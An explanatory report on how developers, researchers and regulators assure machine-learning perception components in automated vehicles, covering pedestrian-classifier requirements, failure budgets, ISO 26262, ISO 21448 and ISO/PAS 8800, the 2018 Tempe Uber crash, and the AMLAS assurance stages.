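# What developers, researchers and regulators need as evidence that machine learning components are safe

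## What has to be shown before a learned classifier is trusted in a vehicle?

An emergency-braking system in a car has to tell a person from a traffic cone. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged, has to recognise pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and signs well enough to drive among them. Engineers use machine learning to build this ability into a learned component, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A classifier is a learned component that assigns an input to a category, such as pedestrian or cyclist.

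Before a learned classifier goes on the road, someone has to assure it, which means producing evidence, and the reasoning that connects it, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that a user can delete a blurred photo and barely notices an odd word in a translation, but a similar error in a self-driving car can cause irreversible harm.

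### From camera image to brakes

To train a pedestrian classifier, engineers collect camera images and people label what each one shows. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by aerospace, rail and car engineers, describe the general form. The training set is a list of pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ), where xᵢ is an input such as an image and uᵢ is its correct label. The model is a function h with adjustable numbers θ, the weights. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's answer lies from the label, and training searches for the weights that make the average loss over the n examples small:

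(1/n) Σ ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ)

Engineers hold back some of the data to compare candidate models and tune the training. They keep another set apart to test the finished model on images that had no influence on it. The finished model always differs from the ideal function. The chosen family of models may not contain that function, the training set is only a sample of the world, and training may stop at a mediocre solution. More data reduces only the error that comes from sampling.

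A trained classifier returns a label and a score, such as "pedestrian, 0.83". The score ranks outputs from weak to strong, but ordinary training does not ensure that 83 of every 100 objects with this score are pedestrians. Engineers set a threshold above which the vehicle treats the object as a pedestrian. With a lower threshold, the vehicle detects more pedestrians but also misclassifies more shadows and signposts as pedestrians.

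In a car, the classifier is usually part of a detector, which also locates the object. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open emergency-braking system built around YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a common type of detector. YOLO divides the image into a grid of cells. For each cell, it predicts boxes that may contain an object, a confidence score for each box, and a class for the contents. When boxes overlap heavily, it keeps one and drops the duplicates.

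SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive, is deliberately tiny. SMIRK still includes every step from sensor to brake. A radar detects and tracks an object ahead, and ordinary code computes the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the pedestrian recogniser assesses the part of the camera image where the radar found the object. A runtime monitor, a mechanism that checks a component or its inputs during operation and can trigger a safer response, rejects out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. If the recogniser identifies a pedestrian and the monitor does not reject the input, the braking module applies full braking. SMIRK does not brake when the monitor rejects an input, so the monitor guards against false alarms but causes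 more missed pedestrians if engineers set it too strictly.

A full ADS has more stages. Tracking joins detections from successive moments into one moving object, prediction estimates where that object will go, and planning picks a path and speed that avoid it.

Engineers assess a vehicle's safety in terms of hazards, which are conditions of the whole vehicle that can lead to harm. Borg and colleagues found two for SMIRK. In a "missed pedestrian", the car fails to brake for someone. They rated the severity very high but the situation controllable, because the driver can still brake. In "ghost braking", the car brakes hard for nothing, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The rating for missed pedestrians holds only while a driver watches the road. If the driver isn't watching, the same classifier, with the same error rate, is far more dangerous.

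### Why conventional software assurance falls short

Conventional assurance starts from requirements. Engineers specify what the system must do, then break this down into requirements for each component and each unit of code. Reviewers check the code against its requirements, and testers link each test to a requirement so that missing requirements or tests can be found. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, follows this process, which engineers draw as a V with specification down the left arm and testing up the right.

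SMIRK's time-to-collision routine fits the scheme well. It divides the distance to the object by the closing speed, so 40 metres at 20 metres per second gives two seconds. A reviewer can read the division and ask what happens when the closing speed is zero, and a tester can check values just above and below the four-second limit.

The first step, writing a complete specification, fails for a pedestrian recogniser. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People crouch, sit in wheelchairs, carry umbrellas and push bicycles. Rules capture only part of this category and examples have to supply the rest, which is why engineers turned to machine learning for the task. Writing requirements more carefully would not solve the problem. The training set serves as the specification instead, and it is always incomplete.

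Engineers can still write a partial specification for a classifier. Salay and colleagues suggest that if every pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, engineers can use that property to filter out false detections. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) recommends, as a general rule, writing the strongest possible partial specification of behaviour and adding a specification of the data set. Reviewers can then check the data against its requirements, even though they cannot check the classifier against a full definition of a pedestrian.

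Code review fails for another reason. A reviewer can read the logic of the time-to-collision routine in its code, but a neural network's behaviour lies in its weights, and no single weight stands for "leg" or "dark coat" in a form that a reviewer could approve. Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of the 34 software techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual units of code, such as a ban on reusing variable names, do not apply to learned components at all. Code walk-throughs need adapting, while techniques that treat the unit as a closed box, such as tests at boundary values, carry over unchanged. Retraining adds a difficulty that ordinary code does not have, because even with the same training set it can produce a structurally different network, and engineers can then reuse little of the earlier safety assessment.

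Test results are usually summarised as an average miss rate, which is misleading because it doesn't show whether the misses are concentrated on the same people. One of SMIRK's requirements allows the classifier to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and each image carries an independent 7% chance of a miss. The chance of missing a pedestrian in five consecutive images, or for half a second, is 0.07 to the fifth power, about one in 600,000. The average would be the same if the classifier detected 93% of pedestrians in every image and never detected the other 7%. Real errors tend towards this second pattern, because successive images of one person, such as someone in a dark coat under a broken street lamp, resemble each other. Borg and colleagues therefore added a requirement on runs of five consecutive images. The unit that matters for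 safety is the encounter, one occasion on which the vehicle must recognise an object such as a pedestrian to act safely.

Average accuracy also depends on the mix of cases in the test set. If one pedestrian in a hundred in the test images wears dark clothes at night, and the classifier misses half of them, overall accuracy drops by only half a percentage point. On a route where such pedestrians are common, the classifier would miss many people. Accuracy therefore has to be judged against the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations the component will meet in use. Training sets may under-represent dangerous situations because these are rare.

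Nothing has broken in any of these cases. Missing people in dark clothing is a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in what a system can do, whereas the classic fault-finding methods are designed to find malfunctions. Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone can lower the error rate enough for the most safety-critical functions. They recommend building the surrounding system to tolerate errors, for instance by adding a second recogniser, trained on different data, and raising a warning when the two disagree. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, go further and hold that safety considerations are meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context. A death in Arizona in 2018 supports this view.

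### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h). An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

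| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
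| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds, gentle slowing planned |

The first label came from radar and the later ones from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. None came from the camera, but the same lesson applies to a camera-based classifier.

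The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, which was early enough, but the way the software used labels kept it from predicting that she was walking across the road. It predicted an object's path from the typical goal of its category and from the object's earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the woman as a new object. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. As a result, it predicted that she would stay still when her label had just changed, and that she would move along the road with the traffic when a label lasted a moment.

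A correct label would not have been enough by itself. The software had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross away from crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it labelled her a pedestrian continuously. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a comment on a system-safety mailing list, says the software lacked a rule for recognising that an object was on a collision course with the car, whatever the object was. The commenter argued that any proper hazard identification would have shown that the categories were unsuitable.

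The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking. Uber added this pause, called "action suppression", because it feared violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow the car gently. Based on the recorded speeds, if the car had braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment of recognition, it would have reached the point of impact at about 18 mph, instead of the 39 mph at which it hit her. This estimate ignores the time that brakes take to build up force.

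Volvo's emergency braking might have intervened, but Uber had designed its system to switch it off during automated driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which makes its results optimistic, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also staged the scene on a closed course with a standard XC90, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

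The operator was the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds until about one second before impact. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also noted that people are very poor at watching automation that rarely fails, and that Uber had made the task harder by cutting the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. Supervisors seldom reviewed the video from the cabin.

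The organisation that made these choices had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. It trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The organisation knew that people cross mid-block, but nobody had built that knowledge into the software that predicted where people walk.

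Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to expect mid-block crossings and to remove the braking pause. In Uber's own simulation, a September 2018 version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes at once, and the classifier's output was also better, so it cannot show which change would have saved her. An accuracy score for the classifier would have given little warning of the danger, because labelling a person with a bicycle as a "bicycle" looks like a mild error in a test. The error became dangerous because the tracker discarded the object's history, the planner delayed braking and the driver was not looking.

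### Three groups and their decisions

A developer decides whether to release a component, restrict it or fix it. After the Tempe crash, Uber stopped testing, repaired the software and resumed nine months later at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. To make such decisions, a developer needs evidence showing which pedestrians the classifier misses, in which conditions, and how the rest of the vehicle responds when it does. Developers can get this evidence because they have the model, the data and the driving logs. They may use it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After release, they can track safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a safety claim still holds in service. In Tempe, the number of label changes per encounter would have been an informative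 indicator.

Researchers decide whether a claim about a method is true and how far beyond the original experiment it holds. Evidence can support such a claim without justifying deployment of the product it came from. Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's code, data and whole safety case so that others can examine whether the AMLAS method works as intended, but they warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

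A regulator approves a vehicle, restricts it or orders a recall, usually without access to the model or its training data. What it can ask for depends partly on the law. Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares compliance itself and the authority acts when it finds a defect. In 2018 Arizona required no application from companies that tested automated cars with a person on board. Its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. A regulator can judge such a plan without examining the neural network, if it has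 some way to check that the company's account is true.

Ashmore and colleagues wrote their survey for much the same three audiences, but other people also have a stake. Safety engineers connect the classifier's errors to hazards, suppliers have to tell carmakers what their components can do, and independent assessors check the argument. Because passengers and pedestrians need explanations that assume no technical training, *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) classes them separately from technical groups and regulators. Pedestrians bear much of the risk, and mostly only the regulator makes decisions on their behalf.

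## How does a hazard on the road become a requirement on a classifier?

Whether 95% accuracy is good enough depends on the vehicle the classifier is used in, because the same errors can be harmless in one vehicle and deadly in another. Engineers therefore start by identifying the vehicle's hazards and setting a safety goal for the whole vehicle. They then work out what perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, must deliver to meet that goal. Finally, they turn this into figures that they can test the classifier against within a stated operational design domain (ODD).

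### From hazard to safety goal

ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (the situation is very unlikely) to E4 (highly likely), and controllability from C0 (people can generally avert the harm) to C3 (they can hardly do so, or not at all). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that combines these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Higher levels require a more rigorous development process. Events below level A are labelled QM ("quality management") and need only ordinary quality control.

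For an event rated S3 and E4, the table gives ASIL B if a driver can easily control it and ASIL D if nobody can. SMIRK's "missed pedestrian" hazard can therefore move up two levels in an ADS with no driver watching.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, follow a hypothetical hazard down to the training data. An automated vehicle passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is staying in the lane at a speed that leaves no time to stop. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. Nolte and colleagues deliberately leave machine learning out of this goal, because a broken sensor, a weak classifier and a gap in the specification can all cause the same collision.

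Engineers then look for causes. One functional insufficiency is that the vehicle cannot predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, because the specification does not say that the ODD contains hidden areas where pedestrians may stand. The engineers add such areas to the vehicle's model of the world and require the vehicle to respond to people who may emerge from them. They also require the training set to contain labelled hidden areas. A more accurate pedestrian classifier would not have helped, because the pedestrian does not appear in the camera image until they step out.

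Where the pedestrian is visible, the requirement on perception has to state which pedestrians matter and how early the system must detect them. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) points out that missing a pedestrian in or near the drivable area can have quite different consequences from an error in an empty scene. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate the person to within one metre along the road. According to the paper, no current perception system can do this every time, so the requirement needs a tolerated failure rate.

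### A budget for missed pedestrians

Suppose, for illustration, that society tolerates one pedestrian collision from a missed detection per 100 million km, where a missed detection means that the system fails to recognise the person in time to stop. If a pedestrian is in the vehicle's braking path once per 1,000 km, the vehicle has 100,000 such encounters over 100 million km, so the system may miss one in 100,000.

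Werling and colleagues use the general form of this calculation. They describe the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. For short-lived situations they write:

injury rate = λ × p_b × p_c × p_i

Here λ is how often the situation occurs, p_b the probability that the vehicle behaves hazardously in it, p_c the probability that this leads to a collision, and p_i the probability that the collision injures someone. Engineers set the tolerated rate on the left and solve for p_b. The pedestrian budget counts collisions, so p_i drops out, and it assumes that every miss ends in a collision, so p_c is 1:

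p_b = (1 / 100,000,000 km) ÷ (1 / 1,000 km) = 1 / 100,000

If half of the missed pedestrians got out of the way, the vehicle could miss twice as many. If pedestrians stepped into its path every 100 km, it could miss only one in a million. The requirement therefore depends on the ODD as much as on the vehicle, and a developer cannot reuse it in another city without checking how people behave there.

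Choosing the tolerated collision rate is a value judgement that engineering cannot settle. Abbaspour and colleagues list principles that developers use under ISO 21448, such as keeping the risk as low as reasonably practicable or requiring the new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces. BMW's framework uses a "positive risk balance", meaning that at each level of injury severity, the system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, with a safety margin.

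The budget is also an average, and developers have to decide how to divide it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that a regulator and a developer start from one tolerated failure rate, divide it among the ways an emergency-braking camera system can fail, and weight each failure by how often the vehicle meets the conditions in which it occurs. Suppose nine in ten pedestrian encounters happen by day and the classifier misses one in 200,000 of those. It could then miss about one in 18,000 at night and still meet the overall budget, although each pedestrian at night would face eleven times the risk. A developer or regulator who finds that unacceptable has to set a separate limit for the night.

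### Why accuracy per frame is a different quantity

Developers usually measure a classifier's performance on single camera images, called frames. Suppose it misses the pedestrian in 5% of frames and gets ten frames in an encounter. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all ten would be 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in 10 trillion, which is a hundred million times lower than the budget allows.

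But a classifier that misses a person in one frame tends to miss them in others too, as in the SMIRK example. If the 5% of frames it misses all show people it never recognises, it misses one encounter in 20, which is 5,000 times the budget. Even a classifier that never recognises one pedestrian in 10,000 exceeds the budget tenfold, although this adds only 0.01 percentage points to its miss rate per frame.

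The probability of a miss also depends on how many detections the vehicle needs before it brakes. A vehicle that braked after any one detection would often brake unnecessarily, so engineers usually require several. If the vehicle brakes only when at least six of the ten frames show a pedestrian, the probability of a miss rises from one in 10 trillion to about one in 16,000, which is six times the budget even if errors in different frames are independent.

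Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through such a rule for a NASA example, an aircraft that has to recognise "No Entry" signs while taxiing. The camera system gets 12 images of a sign and confirms it if at least six show a detection. The safety assessment tolerates two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. With p as the miss rate per image, and independent images, the probability of missing the sign is that of seven or more misses:

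P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. The budget allows p to be at most about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives roughly one missed sign in 20,000.

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent. He defends assuming independence to set the requirement but rules it out for verification, where testers must use realistic, correlated sequences. The per-encounter requirement must therefore still apply alongside the per-frame one.

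A developer who cannot meet the budget with one recogniser can combine several. Werling and colleagues describe a design with separate camera, radar and lidar channels, in which the vehicle brakes if at least two channels signal that it should. In the illustrative example, each channel could then miss about one encounter in 550 and the vehicle would still miss only one in 100,000. This calculation again assumes independence, here that the sensors' misses are unrelated. The three channels use different physical principles, and Werling and colleagues also train them on separate data sets to make joint failures less likely.

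### What the three road-vehicle standards ask

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a software bug or a failed chip. Besides rating hazards and tracing requirements, developers must follow methods that match the ASIL and estimate how often random hardware failures would violate a safety goal. But the standard assumes that the specified behaviour is safe. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If the specification doesn't require the vehicle to slow down for them, driving into one at speed is not a malfunction, and the standard calls for no protection against it. The standard also expects developers to correct every error they find, which they cannot do for a perception system because it will always have occasional failures.

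A developer needs both an ASIL and a failure budget, because the ASIL determines how carefully to guard against bugs and the budget limits how often perception may fail. In another illustrative example from Werling and colleagues, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours of driving. One collision in ten would be fatal, and they tolerate one death from this cause per billion hours. The vehicle may therefore fail to react in five of every 10 million such encounters. The ratings for the same event (S3, E2, C3) give only ASIL B, the second-lowest level.

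ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", covers functional insufficiencies. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour even though nothing has broken, set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk, derive measurable targets for each class of scenario, and keep monitoring after release. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm show why developers must also apply ISO 21448 to parts labelled QM. They analyse a driver-assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If perception wrongly judges a road suitable, drivers let go where they should be steering. The ISO 26262 analysis resulted in QM because the driver remains responsible. The ISO 21448 analysis found that the same error could cause severe injuries, so it required an assessment of the remaining risk.

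For systems at Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the tolerated risk for the vehicle into performance targets for components. Werling and colleagues complain that it is vague about how to do this. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither standard mentions deep neural networks, the type of model behind most modern perception.

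ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is meant to fill that gap. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The specification addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements, according to the scope text published by BSI, the British standards body. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that the specification adapts the ISO 26262 development cycle by allocating safety requirements to the AI system. Its recommended measures include redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples).

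ISO/PAS 8800 does not explain how to derive a classifier's requirements from an analysis of the whole vehicle. It starts from requirements that someone has already derived, a criticism made both by Nolte and colleagues, whose team includes engineers from Mercedes-Benz and the truck maker MAN, and by Werling and colleagues at BMW. It also gives no details for specific techniques such as deep neural networks, and Werling and colleagues note that its methods do not vary with the integrity level. A developer can therefore follow all three documents and still have to work out how many misses are tolerable given the number of collisions that are. A regulator who wants to know whether a miss rate is low enough should ask for that derivation, because a statement of compliance will not contain it.

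### A full derivation for lane centring

Published examples of the whole derivation are rare. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the literature and found little work that systematically derives requirements for learned components from system requirements. They also found few concrete solutions for traceability, the ability to follow each requirement back to its source and see the reason for it. Researchers have no agreed definition of robustness, and many study only narrow forms of it, such as resistance to image noise. The survey does not report its search method or the number of papers reviewed, so "little" and "few" are expert judgements rather than counts.

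The York group then tried to supply an example. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, took one function, a camera-based system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second (112 km/h). A learned component detects the lane markings. The main requirements, from top to bottom, are:

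| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with less than one failure per 100 million hours |
| Perception | Never misjudge the sideways position by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row |
| Perception | Never rely on earlier lane markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane detector | Never go 94 frames in a row without detecting a marking |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 88.9%, recall above 91.0%, precision above 99.5% |

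Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real. The middle rows are the most useful part of the example because they limit how long an error may last, and a car drifts out of its lane only when errors persist.

The step to the model's accuracy is much weaker. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of 143 consecutive failures to stay below six in 10 billion. To allow for correlation between frames, they assume that failures compound by 5% per frame, which gives a maximum error rate of 2.7%. If frames were independent, the same limit would permit an error rate of about 86%, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed correlation. Multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% higher than the last, reproduces the 2.7%, but those probabilities pass 100% after about 75 frames, so the formula cannot describe how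 a real detector fails. The final requirement then permits an error rate of 11.1%, four times the derived limit. They justify this by citing other safeguards in the system and validation results, but give no calculation. Outsiders can find these weak points because the paper records each step, which they could not do from a target of 88.9% alone.

For robustness, the case study divides the operational design domain (ODD) into "partial operational domains". It starts with one set of conditions, such as sunny weather, then varies one attribute at a time, for instance by adding rain, until the domains together cover everything that affects the detector. It leaves out attributes that probably don't matter, such as air temperature, but records the omission. The model has to meet its performance requirements in each domain, so good results in sunshine cannot compensate for bad ones in rain, as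 they could if only average performance counted. The case study derives figures for the first domain only and reports no test results for a detector.

For the illustrative pedestrian classifier, such a requirement might read: "On city streets at up to 50 km/h, the system shall recognise a pedestrian in the braking path in time to stop in all but one of 100,000 encounters, and shall meet this limit separately by day, at night, in rain, and for partly hidden pedestrians." Testing this is difficult because a lower tolerated miss rate requires more test encounters.

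### Are the training data the real specification?

Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, object to this approach. In conventional safety-related software, high-level requirements define what the software must do, and low-level requirements specify how, often in pseudo-code. Nobody writes low-level requirements for a learned component's behaviour, and Banks and Ashmore conclude that the training data are themselves a form of low-level requirements. They add that if engineers could write down the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related task.

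Developers should therefore examine data as carefully as requirements. Banks and Ashmore list nine properties to establish, including that the data are sufficient, unbiased and consistent, and that they cover abnormal inputs such as a failed sensor. In their example, a fictional drone has to detect its own landing. A very smooth landing on wet ground may produce almost the same sensor readings as flight but be labelled "landing". The data then contain contradictory requirements, and the designers may have to add another sensor.

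The objection is right about the low-level requirements, but the higher-level ones are still needed. The first of the nine properties is that the data match the intent of the high-level requirement, and a reviewer can check this only if someone has written that requirement down. No collection of labelled images contains the figure of one miss in 100,000. A reviewer also cannot tell from the images what is missing from them. In the example of the parked vehicles, the hazard analysis showed the need to label hidden areas. Labels are also an inconsistent specification. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time.

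Engineers do write requirements for learned components. In *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns*, Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann (2023) collected examples from industry and academia and identified recurring patterns. Written requirements can set the tolerated miss rate, the operating conditions and what the data must contain, while the training examples define what a pedestrian looks like. A developer therefore needs evidence about the data as well as test results.

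### When requirements fall behind the model

Developers retrain models, replace sensors and extend ODDs, and the written requirements may not be updated to match. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) call this problem "requirements debt", by analogy with the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. Between March and June 2025 they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly from the Swedish automotive industry, for about an hour each. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, with good agreement, and grouped more than 800 passages into themes.

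Saeeda and Abraham identify several ways the debt builds up. In "semantic drift", the documents no longer describe what the retrained model does. A validation backlog grows when software updates arrive faster than teams can re-check them. When a new camera or lidar changes resolution and range, teams do not update every requirement and test that depends on them. Rules and consumer safety tests increasingly differ between countries, so teams maintain several versions of the same requirement. One machine-learning engineer described accepting a decline in performance if "an improvement somewhere else" was more important. That may be reasonable for an average score, but it is dangerous if the decline affects a group of pedestrians with its own safety limit.

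The interviews show that practitioners recognise these problems, but not how common the problems are or whether they have caused accidents. Some categories are also better supported than others. For example, the only published evidence that new computing hardware makes old verification results obsolete is one remark about a future move to quantum computers.

Saeeda and Abraham recommend that companies keep a register of overdue re-validations and maintain versioned links between requirements, data and models. For the pedestrian budget, those links would have to include the assumption of one pedestrian in the braking path per 1,000 km. If the company extends the service to streets where people step out ten times as often, the limit falls to one miss in a million encounters, and the old test results no longer show that the unchanged classifier is good enough.

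## What evidence must a developer collect from data, training and testing?

Once a developer has a limit on missed pedestrians, they need evidence that the classifier meets it. Test results are the most direct evidence, but they mislead if the test images are too similar to the training images or leave out difficult cases. The developer must therefore also document the data and training. AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring learned components, sets out what to produce at each step. Hawkins and colleagues published it as a guide in 2021, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the current version.

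AMLAS is mainly for components, such as pedestrian classifiers, that learn from labelled examples before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Each stage produces artefacts (documents, data sets or models) and ends with a short argument that links the artefacts to a claim. Developers usually repeat stages because they may have to return to the data or the requirements after a failed test.

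| Stage | Main artefacts | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component; descriptions of the system and its environment | The component meets its share of the vehicle's safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements for the model; results of checking them | The model's requirements preserve the intent of the component's requirements |
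| 3. Data | Data requirements; three data sets; results of checking them | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The model; a log of development decisions; internal test results | The development approach was suitable, and the model passes the developers' own tests |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results, sometimes with mathematical proofs | The model meets each safety requirement on inputs that played no part in its development |
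| 6. Deployment | A log of deployment assumptions; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle |

Paterson and colleagues work through the stages for a stop-sign detector. In stage 1, they require it to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

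In stage 2, they replace these three limits with one, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the location. The component must reach 0.90 in rain, fog and glare, and for damaged or partly hidden signs. Combining the limits is the weakest step in the example, because a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Paterson and colleagues accept that the developer must show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three limits, but they don't do the calculation. The 2021 guide itself warns against relying on a single measure. Testing the three limits separately would be safer.

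In stage 4, the developers train many candidate models. Several meet the requirements, so the developers choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections and record their reasons in the log. In stage 5, independent testers add difficult images, such as obscured signs in fog and low light, and increase simulated fog until the model fails. The developers then have to show that fog in the ODD stays thinner than the level at which the model fails. In stage 6, the developers compress the model to fit the vehicle's computer. Compression can reduce accuracy, so they repeat the tests on the actual hardware.

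Stage 6 changed most in the 2025 version. The 2021 guide called for an "erroneous behaviour log", a list of the mistakes the model is likely to make, so that engineers could design the rest of the system to tolerate them. The new version replaces this with a log of assumptions about hardware, software libraries and expected inputs, and adds a check that the real platform matches them. It also distinguishes monitoring the running component from reviewing whether its requirements are still suitable. Keeping the older log as well would still be useful, because checking the platform does not show which mistakes the model makes.

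### Four properties of good data

AMLAS takes four properties from the survey by Ashmore and colleagues: data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

Data are relevant if they match the vehicle's environment and equipment. For pedestrian images, a developer compares the camera and its position with the vehicle's own, and the roads and people with those the vehicle will encounter. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developer has to remove images of signs that British roads do not have.

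Complete data cover all the conditions that could affect the classifier. A developer can check this with a coverage table, which has one row for each combination of conditions. Three levels of lighting, four poses, three degrees of occlusion (how much of the person is hidden) and three distance bands give 108 rows. Each row should list the number of different people and places as well as the number of images, because 900 images of half-hidden people walking at night could all show the same person on one street.

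These tables grow quickly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which make 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover everything, but expect developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. Some scenes are too dangerous to film, such as a child running in front of a fast car. Developers can simulate these if they can show that the differences between simulated and real images do not matter.

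Accurate data have correct labels. In a label audit, a second person labels a random sample of images without seeing the first set of labels, and the developer compares the two. The second person has to search the whole image, because the worst error is an unlabelled pedestrian. If the classifier misses the same pedestrian, the test records no error. Dim and half-hidden figures are hard for both people and classifiers to spot, so the audit should include extra images of them. The way labellers settle disagreements also affects the accuracy of the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

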